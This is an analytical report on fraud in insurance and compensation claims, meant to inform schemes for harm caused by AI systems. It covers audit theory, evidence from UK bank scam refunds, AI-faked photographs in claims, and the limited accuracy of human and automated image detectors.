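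Generative AI may make some of these signs less useful. A chatbot can turn a muddled story into a clear one and produce an invoice without obvious flaws, but it can't change the policy's start date. Dionne and colleagues allow for liars who can hide a sign, and show that the sign remains useful as long as it is more common in false claims than in honest ones. Suppose a vague description appears in 40% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. If half the liars learn to fix it, the figures become 20% and 10%, and the sign still helps. If three quarters do, both figures are 10% and the sign no longer helps. A scheme for AI harm would do better to rely on signs that the claimant doesn't write, such as when the account was opened or how many other claims came from the same device.

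### Why a promise to audit is hard to keep

All of this assumes that the insurer will do the audits it has promised. Suppose it announces that it will audit half of all £3,000 claims, everyone believes it, and the false claims stop. Each audit still costs, say, £280 but finds nothing, and a manager will eventually ask why the insurer is paying for them. If the insurer stops auditing, false claims become profitable again. *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) examines what happens when customers foresee this and don't believe the promise.

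In the simplest version, an insurer that can't commit to audits in advance will audit only if an audit saves at least as much as it costs. If a share s of claims are false, an audit saves s × d × L on average, where d is the chance of detecting a false claim and L is the payment. With a £3,000 payment and 90% detection, a £280 audit covers its cost once about 10% of claims are false. The insurer audits less when the share is lower, which makes lying more attractive, and audits more when it is higher, which makes lying less attractive. The share therefore settles at about 10%, and some fraud persists because the insurer would stop auditing without it.

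In this calculation, the price of a forgery and the size of the penalty don't change the share of claims that are false. A heavier penalty lets the insurer audit less often, and cheaper forgery means it must audit more often. Weaker detection raises both the share of false claims and how often the insurer must audit. If audits expose only half the false claims, about 19% of claims must be false before an audit is worth its cost. For the £20 refunds, an audit costs more than the payment, so it would lose money even if every claim were false.

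Honest customers pay for this through their premiums. Picard found that their loss could be large enough to close the market. He proposes a common agency that takes over the cost of monitoring, so that each insurer has less reason to skimp on it. Insurers that cover AI agents could similarly fund a joint laboratory to examine interaction logs, which would also save each of them from hiring its own specialists.

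Customers would still have trouble knowing whether an insurer was keeping its promise. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that random audits are extremely difficult to monitor from outside. Suppose an insurer promises to audit half of all claims, and someone hears of three that it paid without an audit. They can't conclude that it has broken its promise, because an insurer that kept it would still leave all three unaudited one time in eight. A public fund would be easier to monitor, since a law could set its minimum audit rate and a government auditor could count the audits.

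Dionne and colleagues conclude that deterring fraud requires some audits that are expected to lose money. An investigation unit that has to make a profit will drop those audits. Paying investigators the same bonus for every liar they catch has a similar effect, because they will concentrate on the kinds of claimant most likely to be lying and neglect the others.

Insurers can also make audits worthwhile in a less attractive way, by paying less on an honest claim when the audit turns up a missed deadline or an exclusion in the small print. Bourgeon and Picard call this nitpicking. In their model, if an audit of an honest claim saves as much on average as it costs, the insurer will audit even when nobody is lying, and fraud disappears. They argue that customers can benefit because less fraud means lower premiums. Nitpicking is only a second-best solution, since an insurer that could commit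 to auditing should instead pay audited honest claimants a bonus. They also accept that nitpicking may make people feel more entitled to lie, which raises the audit rate needed, though some nitpicking remains worthwhile in their model.

This argument is weak for much AI harm. Someone injured by another party's chatbot didn't choose the insurer and pays it no premium, so they bear the cut without getting any of the benefit.

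### Cheap falsification and flatter payments

Sometimes an audit can't establish the size of a loss. An auditor can confirm that a man spent weeks talking to a chatbot and became distressed, but can't easily tell whether the distress was worth £1,000 or £11,000. Research on costly falsification deals with cases like this, where the insurer has to set payments so that exaggerating a loss isn't worth the expense.

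*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) works out the best contract that gives nobody a reason to falsify. For a broad range of falsification costs, the payment rises by less than a pound for each extra pound of loss, and for the largest losses it doesn't rise at all.

Suppose a crooked repairer charges 60p for every £1 added to an invoice. If the scheme pays an extra 70p for each extra £1 of claimed loss, padding the claim earns 10p per pound. If it pays an extra 60p or less, padding earns nothing. To keep padding unprofitable, payments must therefore rise no faster than the cost of faking the extra loss. If AI tools cut that cost to 5p per pound, payments can rise by only 5p for each extra pound claimed. Even that may be too much, because using a chatbot costs no more for an £11,000 invoice than for a £1,000 one.

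Now suppose three people really have lost £1,000, £3,000 and £11,000, and the scheme has £15,000, enough to cover all three losses.

| Genuine loss | Payment when faking £1 costs 60p | Payment when faking £1 costs 5p |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £2,600 | £4,800 |
| £3,000 | £3,800 | £4,900 |
| £11,000 | £8,600 | £5,300 |

The scheme pays out the full £15,000 in both cases, and nobody gains by exaggerating. But when fakery is cheaper, the shortfall for the person with the largest loss rises from £2,400 to £5,700, while everyone else gets more than they lost. People with large genuine losses are underinsured because the scheme can't distinguish them from people who would falsely claim similar losses.

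Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, assume that the insurer can see whether a loss occurred, even if it can't see how large it was. Under that assumption, only real victims can collect £4,800 for a £1,000 loss. With AI harm, the insurer often can't tell whether a loss occurred, and £4,800 would tempt many people whom no AI system had harmed. A scheme could refuse to pay anyone more than they lost, but at 5p in the pound the three payments would then be £1,000, £1,100 and £1,500, and the person who lost £11,000 would recover less than 14% of it. Flat payments remove the need to check how large a loss was, but the scheme still has to check that it happened, because someone could invent a £1,000 loss.

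Some evidence suggests that insurers behave roughly as the theory predicts. Crocker and Tennyson's *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* examines a large set of liability claims for injuries in car accidents. Their model predicts that insurers will underpay most on the kinds of claim easiest to exaggerate, and the data were consistent with this. The published version adds that the prospect of lawsuits limits how much insurers can underpay. Psychological harm from a chatbot resembles some of these injuries because both depend heavily on the claimant's account. But a car accident usually leaves a damaged car, so the insurer at least knows that something happened.

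A scheme can flatten payments for some losses and not others. *Hardball and the soft touch* (Bond and Crocker, 1997) studies claimants who can make verification more expensive, for example by sending the insurer thousands of pages of confusing logs. Its best contract pays generously for losses that are easy to monitor and underpays others, which gives claimants less reason to obstruct. For the boiler firm, this would mean paying readily for records that the hosting company confirms are gone, and paying a smaller or fixed sum for the customers the firm says it lost. Lacker and Weinberg found that the optimal contract may tolerate some falsification, because the payments that would stop it entirely can leave people with too little insurance.

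### What the formula gets wrong about people

The deterrence formula wrongly assumes that everyone would lie for a profit of one pound. At the insurer that Dionne and colleagues studied, 22% of customers claimed each year, and about 8% of those claims were fraudulent. Only about 2% of the customers who had no accident therefore invented one, although a successful claim paid more than €1,000. Fear of being caught no doubt deterred some of the other 98%, but it probably doesn't explain so much honesty on its own.

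Scruples fit into the formula as part of c. Someone who would need £1,000 to make up for the guilt of lying, and £5 for the forgery, is deterred at an audit rate of 37% instead of 55%. Someone who would need £3,000 never lies at all. So a scheme that audits less than the formula requires will still deter many people, though not the least scrupulous. The review *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud* concludes that opportunistic fraud is more common than planned criminal fraud, and much of it may come from people with some scruples. A chatbot might weaken those scruples, because asking it to "make my claim stronger" may not feel much like forging a document.

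The motor insurer's 2% also shouldn't reassure anyone who runs a settlement fund with an open web form. The insurer's customers had to give their names and buy policies before they could claim, but anyone can file through an open web form, including strangers who only want the money. One such person can file more claims than a thousand honest people.

Penalties are the next weak point. Derrig (2002), in *Insurance Fraud*, notes that much of what people call insurance fraud falls short of a crime, so criminal penalties may not apply to it. Even where they do, a scheme may never find a claimant who used a false name or lives abroad. If it collects its £3,000 penalty from only one in ten of the liars it catches, the penalty is worth £300 on average. With £5 forgeries and 90% detection, the audit rate needed to deter lying is then about 101%, so lying would still be slightly profitable even if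 the scheme audited every claim. Dionne and colleagues show that with no penalty at all, only certain detection deters a person who has no scruples.

An audit that deters nobody can still save money if it happens before payment, because the scheme can reject a false claim without having to recover money from the claimant. For anonymous or foreign claimants, blocking false claims this way is probably most of what audits can do.

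The formula also leaves out the effect of audits on honest claimants. Even under the policy that Dionne and colleagues recommend, 42% of audits are of honest claimants, or about 19,500 people in 500,000 claims. Random selection would have to audit about 307,000 honest claimants to catch the same number of liars.

Some of those audits will go wrong. According to Institut Louis Bachelier's *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?*, the risk of mistaken punishment may lead people not to report a real loss. The same risk also solves the insurer's credibility problem by making the threat of an audit believable.

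Audits can deter honest firms from claiming small losses. Suppose an honest firm faces the 55% audit rate from the earlier example. Each audit takes up £400 of its staff's time, and one audit in twenty wrongly rejects the claim, in which case the firm must also pay a penalty equal to the claim. If the firm has lost £3,000, the expected cost of claiming is £385, so it will still claim. If it has lost £200, the expected cost is £231, so it would do better not to claim.

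## Whether refunds attract false claims: the evidence from UK bank scams

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster. A customer who wasn't scammed can now try to get a payment back by telling the bank that they were. Hundreds of thousands of people have claimed under the rule, so it is a large-scale test of whether easy refunds attract false claims.

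### What the rule requires

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, victims make the transfer themselves. They might pay £600 for a sofa that doesn't exist, or move their savings to a "safe" account because a caller claims to be from their bank. Refunds used to depend largely on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, reports that banks in the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other banks refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

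The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains the mandatory rule, which binds banks and other payment firms. The customer's bank decides the claim and must normally pay within five business days. It can then recover half the refund from the bank that received the money. The customer's bank doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 and may deduct an excess of up to £100, which is meant to keep customers careful.

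The rule covers payments between UK accounts by individuals, small charities and very small businesses. It leaves out international payments, most transfers to a customer's own account at a crypto exchange, and disputes with genuine sellers over goods that are faulty or never arrive.

A bank can refuse a claim if the customer is lying about the scam (first-party fraud). It can also refuse if it proves that the customer showed a "significant degree of carelessness" in failing to meet the standard of caution, which requires customers to heed specific warnings, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and let the bank inform the police. The bank can't apply this standard or deduct the excess if a customer's vulnerability, such as dementia, made it harder for them to protect themselves. A bank that suspects a lie can pause the five-day deadline while it waits for information, but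 it must decide by the 35th business day.

### What happened to scam losses

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle about 95% of these payments, and interviewed banks, consumer groups and others. It compared scams in the rule's first year with scams from April to December 2023, before the regulator published the final rules and banks began to prepare for them. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, counted only losses reported within six months, and adjusted for a yearly summer peak. Losses were about 21% lower under the rule, or £73 million a year.

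The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the banks with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this difference could be chance, since a bank often does better after an unusually bad year even without a new rule.

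The banks' trade association, UK Finance, objects that the method misses scams that take a long time to surface. It counts scams when banks close the claims, and on that basis losses rose by 19% in 2025 (UK Finance, 2026). Frontier Economics replies that many of those claims concern investment scams from before the rule, and that the two sets of data broadly agree once those claims are removed and both sets use claim dates.

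Newer figures are harder to explain this way. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance data for the first half of 2026, when losses to these scams rose by 22% and cases by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, with an average loss of about £690. Buyers usually notice within weeks that goods haven't arrived, so slow reporting probably doesn't explain most of the extra cases. But UK Finance also counts payments that the rule doesn't cover. The regulator's count of claims that qualified for a refund was 6% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than two quarters earlier.

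All these totals include false claims that banks believed. A very large increase in such claims in the first year would have pushed recorded losses up, but losses fell. The totals could still hide a smaller increase in false claims. For example, if genuine losses fell from £100 million to £75 million while successful false claims rose from zero to £4 million, recorded losses would fall by 21%.

### Why one refund rate is 88% and another is 65%

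In the rule's first 18 months, to March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which about 301,500 qualified for a refund, and banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). But Frontier Economics puts the refund rate under the rule at 65%, up from 54% before it.

The regulator calculates the refund rate by dividing the money refunded by the value of the claims that banks judged to qualify. Frontier's evaluation divides it by the value of all confirmed scams, including many that the rule doesn't cover and those where the bank refused to pay because the customer was careless. Suppose customers lose £100 million to confirmed scams, and banks judge that £74 million of claims qualify and refund £65 million. The refund rate is then 88% by the regulator's method and 65% by Frontier's. The £9 million difference between the qualifying claims and the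 refunds consists of excesses, losses above the cap and payments within a successful claim that didn't themselves qualify.

Neither rate measures how many claims were false. Both count a lie as a refunded scam if the bank believes it, and exclude a genuine claim if the bank rejects it as a lie.

### Proved and suspected lies

In the first year, banks rejected 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the money claimed, as first-party fraud. If those rejections were correct, at least 0.2% of claims were false, but the true share could be much higher. Banks would reject 0.2% of claims if one claim in 50 were false and they could prove a tenth of the false ones, or if one in 250 were false and they could prove half.

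Banks suspect far more false claims than they prove. In a survey of 18 firms in the technical volume of the Frontier Economics evaluation, suspected first-party fraud rose from about 1,500 cases a quarter before the rule to about 2,600 afterwards. Customers have reported about 73,000 claims a quarter under the rule, so banks suspected roughly 3.6% of claims. This percentage is approximate because the survey and the dashboard cover different firms and months.

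One firm told the evaluators that "a first-time fraudulent claim is highly likely to be refunded" because the deadlines are so tight. Consumer groups answered that banks can pause the deadline to investigate, and that a bank that doesn't investigate may have little reason to complain. They could both be right, because investigating often isn't worth the money. The average refund in the first year was about £1,060, and the receiving bank pays half, so the sending bank saves only about £530 by exposing a false claim of average size. Some smaller receiving banks wanted to investigate low-value claims that larger banks were less willing to spend time on. The claims that banks rejected as lies were about two and a half times as large as the average claim, as one would expect if banks investigate large claims more carefully.

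The increase in suspected lies came entirely from medium and large firms outside the old voluntary code. These firms more than doubled the share of losses they refunded, from 16% to 35%, which may have attracted false claims. But they had little reason to check whether customers were lying when they refused most claims. Once they had to pay, they had more reason to check, and might have found more suspicious claims even if customers were no less honest than before. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of paid claims would give a much better estimate of how many are false.

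### Careless customers and unhappy buyers

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds made customers less careful. Banks refused about 4% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, and the dashboard figure for the first quarter of 2026 was about 2%. The share of claims from people who had claimed before was already rising before the rule, and it kept rising afterwards, but no faster. In its response to the evaluation, the Payment Systems Regulator said there was no sign of "reckless consumer behaviour".

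The evidence is weak, though. Nobody recorded refusals for carelessness before the rule, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. Some banks also say that carelessness is nearly impossible to prove, and one had never refused a claim for it. A low refusal rate could mean that customers are careful or that banks have stopped trying to prove carelessness.

Most customers had never heard of the rule, which may also explain why they had not yet reacted to it. In January 2025, three months after it began, only 24% of consumers knew about it, and only about half of scam victims tried to get their money back. Among people who had already received a refund, 53% were confident of getting one again, compared with 25% of people who had never been scammed. As more people learn about refunds, both carelessness and false claims could increase. Organised criminals probably learned about the rule much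 sooner than ordinary customers, so low awareness explains customers' behaviour better than that of gangs.

Claims that wrongly blame a scam for a real loss appear to be more common than proven lies. For every 100 confirmed scams, banks rejected seven claims as disputes with genuine sellers. By value, they rejected £16 for every £100 of confirmed losses. One bank imagined a customer who buys trainers from a stranger on Facebook and then complains, "I've been scammed. They're the wrong colour." This customer has paid and is disappointed but hasn't been scammed. Many such customers probably believe what they say. A fraud prevention organisation said that banks also use this reason to reject genuine scams, which would mean that some of the seven were wrongly refused.

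### Why banks differ so much

If every bank had similar customers and applied the rule in the same way, their refusal rates would be similar. They differ widely.

| Decision | At most banks or the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the claim as first-party fraud | Under 0.9% of cases | Over 4%, at two firms |
| Rejects it because the customer was careless | Under 1% of cases at most larger firms | 32%, at one firm |
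| Rejects it as a dispute with a seller | 2% or less of the money claimed | 20%, at five firms |
| Treats the customer as vulnerable | 2% of claims | 38% |

The two firms that reject over 4% of cases as lies may be better at catching liars. If so, and if their customers are typical, most banks are paying many false claims. But the two firms may instead attract a larger share of dishonest customers, or reject honest customers more often. Both were outside the voluntary code, as were four firms whose customers took 4% to 13% of claims to the ombudsman, compared with 1% to 2% at most firms. Some firms may therefore be too quick to refuse claims, although Frontier Economics doesn't link these complaints to refusals for lying.

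Part of the variation comes from how banks record claims. A bank that takes claims by telephone can explain to an unhappy buyer that the rule doesn't apply and may never record a claim, while a bank with an online form records the claim and then has to reject it.

The excess varies just as much. Nine of ten firms outside the code apply it, compared with five of eleven firms that had signed up. A bank that waives it pays the full £100, because the receiving bank's share stays the same. Where banks apply it, someone who falsely claims £80 gets nothing, but someone who falsely claims £2,000 still gets £1,900. Comparing banks directly wouldn't show whether waiving the excess attracts more small false claims, because the banks also differ in their customers and checks. Vulnerable customers are exempt from the excess, which gives false claimants a reason to pretend to be vulnerable too.

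The Payment Systems Regulator wants more consistency. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026, which will consider clearer guidance on caution and on disputes with sellers, and what to do about claims that banks can't resolve in 35 business days.

### Refunds for card fraud and false disputes

Banks also refund customers who say they never authorised a payment. With a card, this can happen through a chargeback, in which the customer disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. A customer can abuse this by buying a television, keeping it and denying the purchase.

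There are few good figures on how many people make false claims. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a survey by the trade publisher's own research arm, in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, roughly double their share a year earlier. The share could have doubled partly because other kinds of fraud fell. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.5% of claimed money that banks rejected under the UK rule, because the survey's figure is a share of fraud losses, while the UK figure is a share of claims and includes only lies that banks were confident enough to reject.

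UK data on unauthorised payments are more reassuring but less direct. The law protects victims, and UK Finance says banks refund almost all cases. Total losses were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025, and the number of cases fell by 17% in the first half of 2026. Losses haven't risen steadily even though refunds are almost certain, but these totals don't separate genuine claims from false ones.

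### How far this carries over to AI harm

A bank can check a customer's loss against its own records, which show when the money left, how much it was and which account received it. The customer can't easily exaggerate the amount, and can lie only about having been deceived.

A chatbot can write a convincing conversation with a fraudster, but a false claim usually needs more than that to succeed. Suppose a man sends £2,000 to a friend and tells his bank that he was buying a motorbike from a stranger who has vanished. After the excess, the pair stand to gain £1,900. But the friend's bank knows who opened the account. It will have to pay £950 if the claim succeeds, so it has a reason to trace the money, and it may freeze the account. If the man instead buys a real motorbike and claims it was a scam, the seller can dispute the claim.

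These obstacles are probably part of the reason that few claims were proven to be lies and that there was no obvious flood of false claims. The UK experience is therefore most useful for AI harms where the payer has similar records.

| Claim | What the payer's own records show | What the claimant could still invent |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a bank to refund a scam payment | The payment, its date and the receiving account | The deception |
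| A user asks an AI company to refund something its agent bought through the company's checkout | The purchase and the user's instructions | That the purchase was unwanted |
| A user asks a chatbot's maker to pay for the results of bad advice | The conversation | That the user followed the advice and lost by it |
| The boiler firm asks its insurer to pay for deleted records | The policy and any earlier claims | The deletion, its cause and its cost |

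Refunds for an AI agent's purchases are the closest match to refunds for bank scams. The company can see that the purchase happened and how much it cost, and the seller may be able to confirm whether the goods were returned. If the banks' suspicions are roughly right, the company might plan at first for a few false claims in every hundred, then check a random sample to see whether the real rate is higher. It should expect more if people can open accounts under false names, which is much harder at a bank.

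The records available for a claim over a chatbot's bad advice are almost the reverse of those for a bank scam. The chatbot's maker may have a complete record of what the chatbot told the user, but no record that the user lost anything. If the claim is for distress, there may be no financial record anywhere, and no payment to limit how much the claimant can ask for. We can therefore infer very little from the UK figures about how many such claims would be false.

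The boiler firm's insurer starts with even less evidence, because it has neither the conversation nor the database. The hosting company's deletion record would give the company much of the protection that a bank has against false claims, but it would still have to check what caused the deletion and how much it would cost to replace the records.

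## Fabricated evidence in insurance claims, and how well it is detected

Unlike a bank, an insurer usually has no records of its own to check a loss against, so it relies on the claimant's photographs and paperwork. Insurers in the UK and the US have published a lot about how people fake this evidence, but much less about how often they do. Their experience is most useful for claims about AI systems that damage physical things, such as the heating system that let a family's pipe freeze and burst. It is less useful for claims that rest on chat transcripts or logs, because there is no damaged object to inspect.

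### What claimants send

Many fakes begin as real photographs. *The White Lie Effect*, a press release from the UK insurer Admiral, lists a designer watch that an AI filter made to look damaged, and a car and some shoes to which claimants had added damage in Photoshop. Someone also changed the number plate in a picture of a damaged car to claim for it twice. Other claimants invent the whole object. One sent Admiral an AI-generated picture of a gold and diamond watch, as Thomas reports in *Fake damage and imaginary watches* for the BBC. Some send unedited photographs of broken luggage that they found on the internet.

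Aviva (2026), another UK insurer, has found fabricated accident scenes, particularly in motor claims. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, also describes police reports of crashes that never happened. Aviva's travel insurance staff also see exaggerated medical and cancellation claims, sometimes with documents that arrive after the event and are unconvincing when read closely.

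Unlike a forged photograph, a forged document can be checked with its supposed issuer. A claims handler can ring the garage about an invoice or, with the claimant's consent, ask a clinic whether it wrote a medical report. This works however good the forgery is, unless the issuer is involved in the fraud, like the boiler firm's friend at the staffing agency. Aviva says a small number of loss assessors, whom claimants hire to prepare their claims, are inflating repair costs in a growing number of property claims.

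John Davies of the Insurance Fraud Bureau, an industry body, told Thomas that opportunistic customers use AI to exaggerate genuine claims, while organised gangs use it to produce fake documents more efficiently. Admiral showed the BBC only fakes that its staff had caught, so any convincing ones that it paid out on without noticing would be missing from its examples. Admiral calls a lot of the images it receives amateurish, but that may only mean that amateurish images are easy to catch.

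### The coffee table in Manhattan

The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes one of the best documented cases. A London-based academic booked a one-bedroom apartment in New York for two and a half months but left after about seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area. The host then told Airbnb that she had caused more than £12,000 of damage, including staining a mattress with urine and damaging a sofa, a television, a microwave, an air conditioner and a robot vacuum cleaner. He also sent photographs of a coffee table that appeared cracked.

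Airbnb told the guest that "after careful review of the photos" she would have to pay the host £5,314. She appealed and offered a witness who had been with her at checkout and would testify under oath that the flat was clean and undamaged. She also pointed out that the damage to the table looked different in two of the host's photographs, which shouldn't happen with genuine pictures of the same table.

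Five days after the Guardian asked Airbnb about the case, the company accepted the guest's appeal and credited her account with £500. When she said she wouldn't book with Airbnb again, it offered £854, a fifth of the cost of her stay. She refused, and Airbnb then refunded the full £4,269, took down the host's negative review of her and apologised. It warned the host that it would remove him if it received another similar report. The host, a "superhost" (a status for experienced and highly rated hosts), didn't respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

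Nobody has publicly established how the pictures were made. The guest believed that the host had manipulated them or generated them with AI, and Airbnb told him only that it could not verify them. SAS, which sells fraud detection software, describes what is evidently the same case less carefully in *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, saying the rental company found that its host had used manipulated images.

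Airbnb is not an insurer, but it decided this claim much as an insurer would, by having a reviewer look at pictures of a flat they had never visited. It was probably less careful than an insurer spending its own money, because the guest would have paid the £5,314. The guest exposed the problem simply by comparing two photographs of one table, which she had a strong reason to do. Many insurance claims, such as one for a policyholder's own cracked table, involve no other person who saw the item and has a reason to dispute the claim.

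### How much fraud insurers detect

British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to annual figures from the Association of British Insurers (ABI) reported in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The value was 14% higher than in 2024, although the number of claims was 2.7% lower. The average rose to £14,300, and Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, takes this as a sign that fraudsters are seeking larger payouts. That may be right, but repairs have also become more expensive, and insurers may be concentrating their investigators on large claims, as the banks seem to do with scam refunds.

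The ABI's figures change slightly after publication. It first reported £1.16 billion and 98,400 claims for 2024. Its latest release gives that year's value as £1.18 billion, and the 2.7% fall it reports implies a 2024 count of about 96,500. Small year-to-year changes are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Contrived incidents, which people stage or invent in order to claim, rose by 30% to around 5,600, though exaggerated losses were still far more common, at 26,900. In travel insurance, detected cases rose by 85% to 4,500 while their total value rose by only 16%, so the average fell from about £3,000 to £1,900. The increase in small cases could mean that generative AI has made it worthwhile to fake evidence for a small payment, or that travel insurers have started to screen small claims they used to pay without checking. The ABI's figures don't show which explanation is right.

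Individual insurers report rises too. Simms (2026), in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*, covers the latest of them.

| Who detected it | Period | Claims | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers in the ABI's figures | 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |
| Aviva | 2025 | More than 18,400 | £233 million | About £12,700 |
| Zurich | 12 months, reported in November 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3 million | About £25,100 |
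| Admiral | 2025 | Not given | £86.8 million | Not given |

These rows probably overlap, so they can't be added together. Aviva counts "suspect" claims, some of which may be genuine. Its total is a record partly because it covers more customers, as it is the first to include the brands Aviva acquired with Direct Line in July 2025. Excluding those brands, the value of the motor fraud that Aviva detected still rose by 39%.

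Admiral detected 71% more fraud by value in 2025 than the £50.9 million it detected in 2024. The company attributes the rise to both more exaggeration by customers and better detection, but better detection could explain all of it. If Admiral caught 35% of fraud by value in 2024 and 60% in 2025, its total would have risen by 71% with no extra fraud. Similarly, the ABI's count may have fallen because fewer people sent false claims in 2025, or because more of the false claims were convincing enough to be paid.

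### How much fraud there is, and how much involves AI

Any estimate of total fraud includes a guess about the part nobody caught. SAS estimates that fraud costs US consumers $308.6 billion a year, and says that about one in ten property and casualty losses includes fraud. A genuine £8,000 claim with £200 of padding counts as a loss that includes fraud, so even if the one-in-ten figure is correct, it doesn't mean that a tenth of the money paid out is lost to fraud.

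The share that involves AI is even harder to find. Aviva says that a growing number of claims come with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, and Admiral says that AI is "increasingly" used, but neither gives a number. Aviva's total for suspect claims of every kind, including staged collisions and inflated bills for hire cars, is more than £230 million. OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident monitor, wrongly attributes that whole amount to people using AI tools.

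Surveys don't show what share of claims contain fabricated evidence. Verisk (2026), which sells anti-fraud tools to insurers, surveyed 300 US claims professionals at manager level or above, and 99% said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. That figure is a share of respondents, so a manager who has seen one altered receipt in ten years counts the same as one who sees them daily.

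An older survey, Claims Journal's *Survey* (2024), did cover the share of claims affected. In it, 64% of UK claims handlers suspected that AI had been used to alter documents in 5% to 10% of cases, and 19% believed that one claim in four had fake supporting documents made with AI or other digital tools. These figures are impressions, collected by Sprout.ai, which sells claims automation. They also look too high. At the European motor insurer that Dionne and colleagues studied, about 8% of claims were fraudulent in any way, most of them surely without AI. The handlers may have counted harmless edits, or remembered suspicious files better than ordinary ones.

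Verisk also surveyed 1,000 US consumers. About 36% thought it at least somewhat likely that they would break an insurer's rules with a minor edit that helped their claim, and 13% found it acceptable to create a photograph of damage that never happened. Respondents risked nothing by saying so, and only about 2% of the motor insurer's customers who had no accident went on to invent one. The answers are therefore better evidence that many people don't regard editing a picture as lying than of how many would make a false claim. Similarly, 53% of the insurance staff believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photographs or documents don't realise it may be fraud.

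As with the banks' refunds, thoroughly checking a random sample of paid claims, including visiting or calling whoever issued the documents, would give a reliable estimate of how many relied on fabricated evidence. This would be expensive, and the result might be embarrassing. Until somebody does it, anyone planning a compensation scheme for AI harm will lack a good estimate to work from.

### Examining the file

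A phone stores metadata with each photograph, including the time, the phone's model and often the place. If the metadata on a picture of Monday's flood date it to last March, the claimant needs to explain the discrepancy. But people can change or delete metadata, and messaging apps often strip them from honest people's pictures. Milliman says this check is easily bypassed. A wrong date is therefore useful evidence, but a correct or missing date proves very little. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests asking for the native file, which is the one the camera saved rather than a copy or screenshot, so that missing metadata are harder to explain away.

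Image forensics also examines the picture itself. A camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise across every photograph, and a patch taken from another image may not match it. Examiners also compare shadows, reflections and traces of earlier compression. Ordinary handling can destroy much of this evidence. Each time an app shrinks or recompresses a photograph to send it, it removes some of the noise pattern. Milliman found that advanced forensic tools often struggle.

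In Milliman's research on photographs of damaged vehicles, people were only 50% accurate at detecting manipulation, and experienced professionals were no better than chance at spotting the manipulated images. The same 50% accuracy can affect honest claimants differently. If half of the test pictures are genuine, someone who trusts every picture scores 50% without suspecting any honest claimant, while someone who tosses a coin also scores about 50% but suspects about half of the honest claimants. Claims handlers also have the policy's start date, the claimant's history and the repair estimate, so they may catch fakes that nobody could spot from the picture alone.

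Insurers seem more confident than this result justifies. Milliman's professionals could not spot edits to real photographs, yet 58% of respondents to Verisk's survey were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos. For deepfakes, the figure was 32%.

#### Trained detectors

Most insurers now use detection software trained on large sets of genuine and AI-made images. In Verisk's survey, 65% used detection tools from outside vendors, 50% had built their own, and 58% used general consumer tools. Milliman warns that many online detectors require the insurer to upload sensitive customer data.

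*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes two main kinds of detector. One relies on artefacts, the statistical traces that an image generator leaves or that a real camera would have left. The other uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with descriptions. Artefact detectors often generalise badly to generators absent from their training data, and compressing, resizing or cropping an image can remove these traces. In an earlier benchmark that the paper cites, artefact detectors often performed near chance on processed images, while detectors built on vision-language models still performed well.

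Better training doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar generators, because AI companies keep releasing new ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes from generators it was trained on and 55% from a new one. If fraudsters use the new generator for half of their fake pictures, the detector catches 75% overall. The insurer may not notice the drop, because the missed fakes are in its files as genuine claims. If it uses those files to train the next version, it will train the detector to treat those fakes as real.

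Small edits cause a separate problem. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tests detectors on 30,000 sets of three images, mostly street scenes, rooms and everyday objects, with some faces. Each set contains a real photograph, a version that an AI tool has partly redrawn, and a version in which only the redrawn patch differs from the original. The median patch covers about 4% of the picture, roughly the size of a crack in a table or a dent in a car door. According to the paper, detectors rely on traces that the tool leaves across the whole picture instead of finding the patch. A detector like that can miss a false crack in an otherwise untouched photograph, and it might flag a genuine photograph that a phone app has processed in a similar way. The edits came from three generators of 2022 and 2023, so newer tools may leave different traces.

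The most recent of these tests, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses images that people had circulated. It contains 600 AI-generated or edited images from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real.

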